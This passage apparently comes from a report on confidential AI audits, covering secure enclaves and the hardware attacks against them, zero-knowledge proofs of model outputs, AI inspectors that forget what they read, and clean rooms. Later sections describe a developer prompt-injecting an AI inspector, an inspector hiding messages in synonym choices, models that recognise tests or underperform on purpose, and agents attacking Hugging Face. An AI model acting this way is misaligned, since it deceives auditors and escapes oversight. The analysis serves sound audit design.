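| No enclave, graphics processor, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave would need about 15 hours to write 500 answers of 200 tokens each, and the graphics processor would need just over 8 minutes. By these figures, the job costs about 48 times as much in the enclave as on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues give the ratio as 21.7, but that matches the ratio for 4 ordinary cores without an enclave.

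Most of the slowdown came from using ordinary processors. With the same number of cores, running the model in the enclave was only a tenth slower than running it outside, though the enclave needed a machine that cost twice as much per hour. The lower scores are a more serious problem for auditors than the slowdown. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, against 58.9% for the version on the graphics processor, partly because it stored its weights less precisely. In a test for dangerous knowledge, a drop like that would make a model look safer than it is.

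Graphics processors with their own enclaves already existed, and in 2024 OpenMined used one, NVIDIA's H100, for a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The trial was a rehearsal that used the public model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the institute likewise used five rows sampled from a public dataset in place of secret data.

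The rehearsal tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and data, and staff on both sides reviewed and signed all the code. This took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call together, including 1 minute and 11 seconds for the computer to move the files, run the test and return the result. People on the call found that the process exposed them to a lot of technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without showing the certificates behind it.

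The researcher could also see GPT-2's whole design. This did no harm because GPT-2 is public, but a developer would not accept it for a secret model.

### Google's pilot with real secrets

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call the first such test of a proprietary "frontier class" model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and two organisations tested it separately:

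- AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used questions from AILuminate, a safety test by the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts, which tried to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Google wanted to prevent test questions from leaking into a model's training, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence that about half had been trained on leaked test questions. Google says that contracts and promises not to keep logs have long kept outside test prompts confidential, but an evaluator cannot easily confirm this. The AILuminate questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. If the enclave worked as intended, MLCommons can reuse them, whereas questions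 sent through an ordinary interface are at best semi-private afterwards.

The test ran in Google's cloud on one H100 attached to an Intel processor with its own enclave technology. OpenMined's software, PySyft, handled the exchange of files and approvals. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

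AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves, so they saw more than a score. This revealed little that Google keeps secret, since any paying customer can read answers from the same model.

*Double Blind Evals* reports neither scores nor the number of questions, so it is evidence that the method can work but not of how safe the model is. It also describes no check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers use.

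The pilot fell short of the full design in three ways, all of which the technical report acknowledges:

- Gemini runs on software that includes Google's own secret components. Rewriting it with only public ones would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could neither read all the code nor have the enclave check all the hidden parts against an agreed list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Google publishes the source code and the expected fingerprints of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the way Google builds it. But nobody else can reproduce the exact file, because building it requires Google's private signing keys.
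- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to work together to cheat, and the cloud company is normally a third party. In the 2024 rehearsal it was Microsoft, which was neither the developer nor the auditor. In 2026 the computer belonged to Google, which had also developed the model. The enclave protects the evaluators' questions well against a Google employee accidentally adding them to a training set, but less well against a deliberate effort by Google to read them, though Google would be risking the reputation of a security product that it sells to other companies.

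An enclave also cannot stop a developer from testing many versions of a model and announcing only the best score. *Double Blind Evals* mentions a lab that did this with 27 private versions on a popular ranking site. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing every audit result in a public log, which would expose the practice if developers had to log every run.

The US government is interested in this kind of testing. In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced an agreement to research ways to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential, for example for national security. The agreement also aims to use the results in voluntary standards. The announcement mentions PySyft but does not commit CAISI to using enclaves.

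### How far can an auditor trust the chip?

An enclave evaluation depends on the secret numbers in the chip. If they leak, or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to vouch for its chips, attestation proves nothing. Some of the chip's lowest-level software is also secret, so outsiders cannot rebuild it. *Double Blind Evals* points out that this software is the same for every customer, which makes it hard for a cloud company to use it against one particular auditor.

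In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published an attack called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, someone with physical access to a server could use the attack to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that some of these were attestation keys from fully updated machines.

An attacker who has an attestation key can sign a false statement. The researchers showed that they could run AI programs without protection while making it look as if NVIDIA's protection was on. An auditor who received such a statement would check the signature, find nothing wrong, and send its questions to a machine whose owner could read them. Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had come out a few weeks earlier, but SecurityWeek notes that they worked only on an older type of memory.

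Google's pilot relied on the Intel and NVIDIA technologies that TEE.fail defeated. There is no sign that anyone attacked the pilot, but staff at Google's data centres would have been best placed to do so.

Chip makers have mostly chosen not to defend against attackers with physical access to the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a trend towards enclaves that run AI programs with very little slowdown, even if this makes them less resistant to physical attacks. Customers therefore have to trust the cloud company to guard its machines. Researchers often assume that the machines are physically secure. *PAL\*M* (2026), a method for proving facts about large models with Intel and NVIDIA enclaves, excludes physical attacks from its threat model.

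So it matters who hosts the enclave. If the developer does, its weights are about as safe as before, and the auditor bears most of the remaining risk. If the auditor does, a successful attack could expose the developer's model, a much greater loss than the auditor's test questions. A neutral data centre with guards and cameras seems fairest, but both sides would have to trust its staff.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips. This makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. Suppose the audit uses three makes of chip, and each has an independent 5% chance of having been broken. The chance that all three are broken, which is what faking the result on all of them would require, is about 1 in 8,000. But an attacker needs to break only one to steal the model, and the chance that at least one is broken is about 14%, up from 5% with a single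 chip. A developer might agree to this for a small model but probably not for its best one.

Other recent attacks are easier to deal with:

- StackWarp, published in January 2026, weakened the barrier between AMD's protected machines and their host. AMD rated it low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for the affected server chips had been available since July 2025.
- Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich made public in April 2026, let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestations on AMD chips. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD has issued patches for three generations of chips.

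An attestation includes the version of the chip's low-level software, so an auditor can reject a machine that lacks the latest patches. This doesn't help with flaws that only the attacker knows about, and flaws can stay out of public view for months. Fabricked, for example, became public eight months after AMD learned of it.

Chip makers also decline to fix some leaks. A method called TDXRay lets the host of an Intel enclave trace which parts of memory a program uses, without reading the contents, and these patterns can give hints about secret data. AMD reviewed the work for its own chips, and its *TDXRay* bulletin calls the techniques "already known, documented, and out-of-scope". AMD leaves it to software developers to write programs whose behaviour does not depend on the secrets they handle.

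### Fitting a large model into an enclave

The H100 in Google's pilot had 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, it could hold at most 40 billion weights, while the largest models have more than a trillion. By using a single chip, Google may also have given competitors a rough upper limit on Flash Lite's size, a figure developers usually keep secret.

Larger models need enclaves that cover several chips and the connections between them. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that graphics processors could not yet do this, but now they can. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's Blackwell chips also encrypt the data that passes between them.

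Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has run GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave across eight NVIDIA H200 chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the trial in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave software.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued that outside evaluators need to look inside models, and considered how they could do so securely from a distance. In its trial, Pour Demain not only questioned GLM-5.1 but also used a free tool from the UK institute to record the model's internal activity inside the enclave. The trial's design also lets an auditor alter that activity, or calculate how a change in the input would affect the output. These are some of the main uses of white-box access, and the auditor would never hold the weights.

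The enclave made GLM-5.1 6.7% slower in ordinary use and 33.4% slower with the inspection tool attached. Graphics processors work at nearly full speed in an enclave, but encryption slows the messages between them and the main processor. A model normally needs very few of these messages for each token, but the tool needs hundreds because it stops at each layer to copy out the activity. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool could avoid some of this delay. Even without that improvement, a three-day audit would take four days, which is unlikely to deter anyone.

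The biggest models need many servers, and neither trial ran a model that way. *Double Blind Evals* names doing so as the next milestone. Participants in the 2024 rehearsal warned that larger clusters could leak secrets in a new way, because the timing of messages between chips may reveal something about how a developer has arranged its model.

### What the results can reveal

An enclave keeps secrets in, but it has to let the results out. How much they can reveal depends mostly on their size.

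A score between 0 and 200 carries less than eight bits of information. If the auditor instead receives 200 full answers of 3,000 characters each, they total about 600 kilobytes, or one three-millionth of the size of a model with a trillion weights, which is too little to smuggle out a large model. But a description of a clever training method or an unusual design might fit into a single answer, so the developer should still check that the auditor's program copies out only the answers.

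Recordings of internal activity are much larger. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, or two megabytes in total. If the 200 answers are 500 tokens long each, the full recording takes up 200 gigabytes, a tenth of the size of the model. A competitor could learn a great deal from the recording, so the auditor should analyse it inside the enclave and take out only a summary, such as how often a pattern linked to deception appeared. This is why Pour Demain's design has controls that restrict and monitor what leaves the enclave.

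The auditor's secrets can also escape through the results. The developer's hidden code cannot send messages, but it helps produce the model's answers and could hide traces of the auditor's questions in them. The developer would get those traces if it received the results. PySyft lets the two sides choose who receives the results, and sending them only to the auditor solves most of this problem. The auditor should still be careful about which answers it quotes in its report.

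An enclave also cannot stop a model's answers from revealing information about the model. Schnabl and colleagues accept that someone who asks a model enough questions may be able to reconstruct part of it, as Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI's models. Limiting the number of questions would help.

### Following up on a surprise

Auditors often don't know in advance what they are looking for, and a strange answer from the model can call for analyses nobody planned. In an enclave, each new analysis may need new code, which both sides have to approve.

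In the 2024 rehearsal, everything except the computing took about 27 minutes, even though everyone was on the same call and nobody needed to protect the model. At that rate, an investigator who needed 40 different analyses would spend 18 hours on approvals. *Double Blind Evals* likewise finds that legal agreements and code review now delay this kind of evaluation more than hardware speed does.

New questions don't have to cause this delay. The agreed program can let the auditor type whatever it likes and read the replies, as the Cambridge design already does for customers. For deeper analysis, the two sides could approve a set of tools at the start, such as one that searches the model's internal activity for a given concept. The auditor could then use the tools in any order, with a limit on how much data each tool can release. It would need new approval only for a kind of analysis that neither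 side had anticipated.

Secure enclaves are less suited to testing AI agents. A realistic hacking test may need internet access, but an enclave has to block or restrict outgoing messages to protect both sides' secrets. The developer also cannot see what the model is doing, so it cannot watch for accidents like those of the summer of 2026.

The team behind Google's pilot speculates that enclaves might make such tests safer. If a model tampered with its own weights or test environment, the fingerprints would no longer match and the enclave would shut down. But attestation normally checks software as it loads, so someone would have to add a check that keeps running during the test. Even that would probably not have prevented the 2026 accidents, because those involved models reaching other people's systems.

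## Can proofs or AI agents inspect a secret in place of people?

An enclave protects both sides' secrets only if the chip works as its maker promises. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead, and lets a developer show that a statement about its model is true without revealing anything else. Another approach puts an AI agent inside the enclave. The agent reads the secret and reports a decision, then the enclave deletes the agent and everything it has read.

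Proofs have improved quickly, and by late 2026 one system could prove that answers came from a model with 400 billion weights. But proofs can only settle questions that somebody has written down in advance. An AI inspector can choose what to examine as it goes, as a human auditor would, but it can also make mistakes or be tricked.

### Proving something without showing it

Suppose Ben cannot tell red from green, and Ann wants to convince him that two otherwise identical balls have different colours, without telling him which is which. Ben holds one ball in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and either swaps the balls or doesn't. He then shows them again, and Ann says whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, Ann could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. If she is right every time, Ben can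 be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

In 2014 Glaser, Barak and Goldston designed a proof of this kind for nuclear disarmament. Buchsbaum and colleagues explain that it lets one country confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning about another country's nuclear technology.

Most proofs about AI models need no back and forth, so the developer can publish one for anyone to check. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of its weights, like the commitments that can accompany escrow. It then writes the model's calculations as a long list of equations. For example, to show that *c* is the larger of two hidden numbers *a* and *b*, the equations require that (*c* − *a*)(*c* − *b*) = 0, which means *c* equals *a* or *b*, and that neither *c* − *a* nor *c* − *b* is negative. The proof shows that the developer has weights that match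 the fingerprint and satisfy every equation.

### The first proofs about models

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to back up test results with such proofs. For each test question, the developer proves that weights with the published fingerprint gave a particular answer. The developer can then publish all the answers or, with a further proof, only the overall score. A customer who suspects that the developer has switched models can demand proof that a particular answer came from the same weights, so no inspector has to visit the servers.

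The models were tiny, and the largest proofs needed a great deal of memory:

| Model | Weights | Time per proof | Size of the key for making proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 4.1 GB |
| Part of an image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small modern language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 219 GB |

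Proving time depends on the number of calculations rather than the number of weights, so nanoGPT took longer than a model four times its size. For a language model, each proof covers one token. Proving a 500-token answer from nanoGPT would take 16 days on one machine, though several machines could share the work. Checking a proof took less than three seconds.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended proofs to training. In its system, ZkAudit, the developer publishes fingerprints of its training data and finished weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask for any calculation on the data or the weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof.

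They tried several audits. Checking whether a film recommender was burying a particular film cost $0.42 for a rough estimate of its ranking and $10.59 for a more precise one. Checking whether any of 1,020 flower photographs in a training set resembled a copyright holder's work cost $108. The most expensive audit, which measured how the film recommendations would change under different conditions, cost $8,456 because it required training the model twice.

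Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare that last figure with the $13 million that an S&P 500 company pays on average for a financial audit. This comparison favors the method, since such a company is far bigger than a recommender trained on 900,000 film ratings. They acknowledge that ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and cannot detect whether someone tampered with the training data beforehand.

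### Proofs for large models in 2026

Proving how a large language model was trained is still impractical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier, and training a large language model takes many thousands of steps.

Proving that a finished model gave a particular answer has become much faster. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports doing this in 14 seconds on a laptop for a nanoGPT about the size of the one that took South and colleagues 46 minutes. The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds that published systems now take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token.

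In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system meant to let customers check that an answer came from the model they asked for and not a cheaper substitute. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model with about 400 billion weights, and its proofs keep the weights hidden. It handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the cost at 70 to 95 times that of running the model normally. At 111 tokens a second, 200 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about half an hour, which an auditor could easily afford.

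By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer but not for a page of instructions on growing a virus. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole replies from models with about 32 billion weights, but takes 41 to 50 times the normal computing time. Its proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. For now, Solberg therefore intends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

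Both systems also replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic can round differently from one run to the next. In one of Solberg's tests, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token only 86% of the time. On two other models, though, the two versions' scores in standard exams stayed within two percentage points of each other. So an auditor needs to know whether customers get the original model or the whole-number version that the proof covers.

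A bigger drawback for auditors is that these proofs hide the developer's model but not the auditor's test. In the design by Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to its weights before the auditor sends any questions, so it cannot adapt that model to the test. But the developer then sees the questions and can train its next model on them, so the auditor has to write a new test each time. Liang and colleagues' prototype took 131 seconds to prove the main calculations of a model with 13 billion weights.

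Buchsbaum and colleagues proposed hiding both with secure multi-party computation, which lets two sides calculate a score together without showing each other what they put in. However, the two sides have to exchange a large amount of data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training even a small image model this way, with protection against cheating, could require sending 5 petabytes, at a cost of $450,000. Testing a model takes far less computation than training it, but leading language models are also vastly larger than that image model.

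### Questions that nobody thought to ask

A developer has to turn a statement into equations before proving it, so a proof covers only a property that somebody has stated in advance. Stephenson and colleagues illustrate the danger with a buyer who wants a forklift but is sold an elephant. The seller proves that the product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses very little petrol. Both statements are true of the elephant, but the buyer didn't think to ask how much water it drinks.

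In the virology test, a proof could show that the model answered only 15 of 200 questions correctly, but not whether it got questions wrong on purpose. South and colleagues accept that a proved result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The auditor could ask for more proofs, about the version without safeguards and about the model after fine-tuning, but it has to think of each one, and each needs its own equations.

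Competitors can also benefit from just knowing that a statement is true. Stephenson and colleagues point out that during the Second World War, merely announcing a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. Similarly, if a developer proved that a model reached a certain score with unusually little computing power, other developers would learn that a better training method exists.

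### An inspector that forgets

An inspector that reads the whole secret can notice what a partial check would miss. People cannot forget on demand what they have read, but software can, like the buyer who takes the pill in *Conditional Recall*. The software's owner could secretly keep a copy of the secret, so the seller needs a guarantee. Running the software in an enclave can provide one, because both sides can check beforehand that the program releases only the decision and deletes the rest.

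*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested forgetful buyers in a simulated market. Each buyer was an AI agent with a question to answer and a budget. Sellers offered it passages from 725 research papers. In one version, the buyer could read passages before deciding which to buy, and forgot any it didn't buy. In the other, it saw only the paper and section titles before deciding.

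One passage on offer was certain to answer the question. Reading before buying made GPT-4 17 percentage points more likely to buy only that passage, Llama 2 18 points more likely, and GPT-3.5 5 points more likely. In a separate test with Llama 2, reading first also led to better answers for the same spending.

The agents made some odd choices. GPT-3.5 tended to buy two paraphrases of the same passage unless it was instructed to argue both sides first. The order of the passages influenced all three models. These models are now very old, and newer ones should choose better. The forgetting was also only a rule of the simulation, and a real buyer could have broken it.

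### A model of bargaining inside an enclave

Stephenson and colleagues put the forgetful buyer in an enclave and calculate what a secret would sell for. Suppose a secret is worth *ω* to the buyer and a fraction *α* of that to the seller if she keeps it. Without protection, she reveals nothing, like Arrow's chemist, so she gets only *αω* and the buyer gets nothing.

With an enclave, they can do the following:

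1. The seller gives the secret to her AI agent, and the buyer gives his agent a maximum price.
2. Inside the enclave, the seller's agent shows the secret to the buyer's agent, and they negotiate.
3. If both accept a price, the enclave releases the secret to the buyer and the payment to the seller.
4. If either refuses, the enclave deletes everything.

The model assumes that the agents split the gains from trade equally. The price is then what the seller could earn alone plus half the gain, or *αω* + (*ω* − *αω*)/2 = *ω*(1 + *α*)/2. Suppose the secret is worth 0.8 to the buyer and 0.4 to the seller. Selling it creates a gain of 0.4, so the price is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the buyer gains 0.2. Arrow's chemist, whose process was worth 100 to the manufacturer and 30 to her, would get 65.

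#### How valuable a secret can an enclave protect?

Because enclaves can fail, Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several companies that run enclaves, so that *k* of them must work together to rebuild it. If *k* companies conspire and nobody notices, each gets *ω*/*k*. If they are caught, each pays a penalty *C*, which includes lost business.

Suppose each company's breach has an independent chance *p* of detection. The chance that all *k* breaches go unnoticed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and the chance that somebody notices at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Conspiring doesn't pay as long as

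(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> × *ω*/*k* ≤ [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>] × *C*

which means that the secret can be worth at most

*ω* = *k* × [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>] / (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> × *C*.

Stephenson and colleagues give the same limit, but the inequality just before it is wrong. It uses *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, the chance of detecting every breach, when it should use the chance of detecting at least one.

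If *k* is 3 and *p* is 0.2, the chance of escaping notice is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the limit is 3 × 0.488/0.512, or about 2.9 times the penalty. Protecting a secret worth $10 billion would therefore require a penalty of about $3.5 billion for each company.

Detection may be much less likely than that. In a rough estimate, Stephenson and colleagues assume a 0.5% chance of detecting a single breach, rising to 4.4% for a conspiracy of three because larger plots are easier to spot. With a penalty of $7.5 billion, enclaves could then protect a secret worth about $1 billion.

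The weights of a leading model may well be worth more than that. The calculation also covers only companies with a business to lose, and the penalty would not deter a foreign intelligence service that broke into a data centre. The inspector must still read the secret somewhere. The companies could compute on their separate pieces without ever joining them, but this is slow. Otherwise, a single enclave holds the whole secret, and a thief could attack it.

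#### What happens when the agents make mistakes?

Stephenson and colleagues also consider a buyer's agent that offers too much or too little by a random amount. The seller's agent rejects offers that are too low, and the buyer's budget limits overpayment. They conclude that the arrangement can still work when the errors are large.

But this depends heavily on the seller's share of the value. With the widest errors considered, the buyer gains on average only if that share is below 6/11, or about 55%. A seller who could earn half the value alone gets 75%, so the buyer would lose on average and should refuse to take part. By the same method, a buyer facing that 75% share can expect a gain only if the errors stay within about 0.29 in either direction, on a scale where the average secret is worth 0.5.

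### Do agents know when it is safe to talk?

The bargaining model assumes that the seller's agent will reveal everything once it is in an enclave. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether real AI models do this. They had 10 models each play a seller's agent answering a buyer's question about an invention. They tested each model with 10 inventions and four descriptions of the agent's surroundings, and ran each combination five times, for 2,000 runs in all. Another AI model scored each reply from 0 (revealing nothing) to 1 (revealing everything).

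| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text said there was no enclave | 0.303 |
| Text said there was an enclave | 0.445 |
| Text said so, and an attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| Text said so, but the attestation check failed | 0.091 |

A claim of security without evidence made the agents reveal almost 50% more, and adding evidence increased this very little on average. But the effect of evidence varied widely between models: after a successful check, the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while that of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.57 to 0.16. After a failed check, all 10 models revealed less than they had when given only the claim.

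Bottazzi and Park did not use a real enclave or attestation. They also assume that an agent reveals more because it feels safer, though it might have other reasons. In an audit, ordinary software can check the attestation before the developer sends anything, so the inspector would not need to judge its own surroundings. The experiment is more worrying as evidence that agents act on claims they cannot verify, because an inspector reads what the developer has written.

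### Using an AI inspector in an audit

An audit is simpler than a sale in one way, because the developer never hands over the secret and the enclave can always delete it at the end. But mistakes could be much more serious. A buyer's agent can lose no more than its budget, while nothing similar limits the harm from passing a dangerous model.

Deletion also removes the evidence behind the verdict, so nobody can find out later why the inspector missed something. The auditor should therefore measure the inspector's error rate beforehand, on models with known faults. In the AuditBench experiments, for example, the AI auditor often missed the planted behaviour even with its best tool. Repeating the inspection with the files in different orders would show whether the order affects the verdict, as it did in the simulated market.

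The developer could also try to manipulate the inspector by putting text in one of its own files, such as a claim that another team has already cleared the model or an instruction to ignore the next folder. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Because both sides have to approve the program in the enclave, the developer may have a copy of the inspector, and could keep rewriting its files until the copy approves them. The inspector would then have the same weakness as test questions the developer has already seen.

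The auditor can make it harder for the developer to practice by keeping the inspector's instructions secret and choosing the inspector's AI model at random from several, after the developer has committed to its files. But the developer then can't check whether the instructions tell the inspector to smuggle something out, so it will want strict limits on the report.

If the report is a form with five questions, each with three possible answers, there are only 243 ways to fill it in, so it carries less than eight bits of information. The developer should still see the questions first, because twenty well-chosen yes or no questions can pick out one possibility from a million. That might be enough to identify an important setting in a training method.

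A written summary would be much more useful, because it could explain what the inspector found and how serious it was. But it could also reveal much more, because the inspector might accidentally describe a training method while explaining a fault. The inspector can also hide a message in the summary. Choosing between two synonyms in 100 places can encode 100 bits, enough for a short password.

*Conditional Recall* suggests having several AI agents check each other's reasoning for leaks. A second agent in the enclave could rewrite the summary in its own words, which would probably scramble a message hidden in the choice of synonyms, and remove technical details that readers don't need. But the agent might also remove or soften an important finding by mistake. The developer could review the summary before release instead, but it might cut findings it dislikes. A sensible compromise is to release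 the completed form automatically and let the developer request cuts only to the written summary, so that it can protect a training method but can't hide a failed test.

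## What can auditors see in a clean room or inside the company?

A clean room is a controlled setting in which named people can inspect secrets but take very little away. They can investigate a surprising finding immediately, without waiting for both sides to approve new code. But nobody can erase what they remember afterward. Lawyers and businesses were dealing with this problem long before AI companies were.

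In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices and systems, an arrangement called embedded assessment. The evaluators expect to learn things they could not learn through an interface. But the developers control much of what the evaluators can see and publish, and by early December OpenAI was in a public dispute with one of its evaluators over access.

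### Reading a competitor's source code

When one company sues another over software, its experts often need to read the other company's source code. The judge can issue a protective order to limit who may see the code and what they may do with it, and the judge can punish anyone who violates the order.

The federal court for northern California, whose area includes Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for such cases. It works roughly like this:

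- The owner puts the code on a computer in a secure room, usually at its lawyers' office. The computer has no connection to the internet or to other computers.
- The other side's experts can read and search the code but not copy it. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure that they don't.
- The experts can ask for printouts of short passages that they need for a report or a court filing. They cannot print code just to read it on paper.
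- Each side tells the other which experts it wants to use, and the other side can object.
- People who have seen the code may not help to write patent applications in the same field until two years after the case ends.

The last rule exists because someone who has read a competitor's code might later draft a patent that covers it, perhaps without realising where the idea came from. Proving this would be very difficult, so the order keeps people out of the work where what they remember would be most useful. An agreement with an auditor could similarly bar its staff from helping another developer train models for a year or two. In California, however, such a ban might be unenforceable, because the state refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

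The limit on watching could also be useful in an audit. A developer has good reason to check that visitors aren't photographing its screens, but it can do that without recording which questions they ask.

When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, it wanted to find its articles in OpenAI's training data, which is much larger than source code. In 2024 OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search the data on two virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run inside larger ones. In a separate lawsuit by book authors, OpenAI offered an inspection at its San Francisco office on a secured computer without internet access. Visitors could take limited notes.

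That November, the newspaper's lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased their work from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original folders and many file names, so the lawyers could not use it to show where the articles had gone. They said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspaper had asked for.

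Auditors who work on a developer's computers run the same risk. They could keep a backup of their notes, but the developer may not want a copy to leave the building. A neutral person could hold an encrypted backup instead.

The case also shows that a judge can order a company to share information it wants to withhold. The newspaper and other publishers wanted a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million, with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

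### Clean teams in mergers

Two competitors that plan to merge have a problem like that of Arrow's buyer. They need to see each other's prices, costs and customer contracts to work out what the merger is worth. But if the merger falls through, they will still be competitors, and they will know each other's prices. Competition law restricts what they can share before the deal closes.

They can appoint a clean team to read the sensitive documents for them. It usually consists of outside lawyers and consultants, sometimes with a few employees who have no part in pricing or sales. Lawyers check the team's report of its conclusions before it goes to the executives.

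Suppose two makers of hospital beds want to merge. The clean team reads every contract and finds that the merged company could save $40 million a year by buying steel together. Each company's executives learn that figure, but not what the other company charges any hospital or pays for steel.

An average can reveal the individual figures behind it. If the report says that two suppliers charge an average of $900 a tonne, an executive who already knows that one charges $800 can work out that the other charges $1,000. Similarly, if an auditor publishes an average for two developers, each can use its own figure to work out the other's. The usual remedy is to include more companies in each average, which is difficult when there are only a few leading AI developers.

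A clean team reports to executives who want to know if the deal is a bad one, and the other company can't remove that conclusion from the report. An auditor's job is harder in this respect, because the developer often gets to check the report before anyone outside reads it.

### Reverse engineering with two teams

Companies also use the term "clean room" for a way of imitating a product without copying it. In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies wanted to sell a program that did the same job as the BIOS, the built-in software that started IBM's personal computer. This would let other manufacturers make computers that ran the same programs as IBM's. But the BIOS was copyrighted, and a programmer who had read it might reproduce parts of it from memory.

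Phoenix divided the work between two teams. One studied IBM's code and wrote a description of what it did. The other, whose members had never seen the code, wrote a new program from that description. Copyright protects how a program is written but not what it does, so Phoenix could argue that any similarities arose because the two programs did the same job. It kept records of what passed between the teams as evidence.

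This method protects the people who receive information, whereas a protective order mainly protects the owner. But it does not protect recipients from every legal claim. A company can infringe a patent without copying anything, for example, and using two teams would not excuse a company that obtained a trade secret by breaking a promise.

Auditors who work for more than one developer could use two teams. The people who worked inside the first company could write down a general lesson, such as "check whether the model behaves differently when it thinks no one is monitoring it". Colleagues who had never worked there could turn this into a test for the second company. If the first company later accused the auditor of passing on a secret, the auditor could produce the written lesson. This would be particularly useful for METR, which has staff working inside Anthropic and has also agreed to assess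 models at OpenAI. But the most useful lessons may be too specific to pass on.

### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only once, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late or too narrow:

- Some of the worst dangers may arise while only the company's own staff are using the model. For example, the model might tamper with the training of its successor.
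- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and what staff do after a warning.
- Some models recognise tests, which makes good behaviour in a test hard to interpret.

Apollo Research's main example is the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose in development long before the final version of the model, so Apollo Research argues that testing that version could not have caught it.

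The incident also put pressure on the companies. On 12 September, days after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies have linked their plans to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the accord pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

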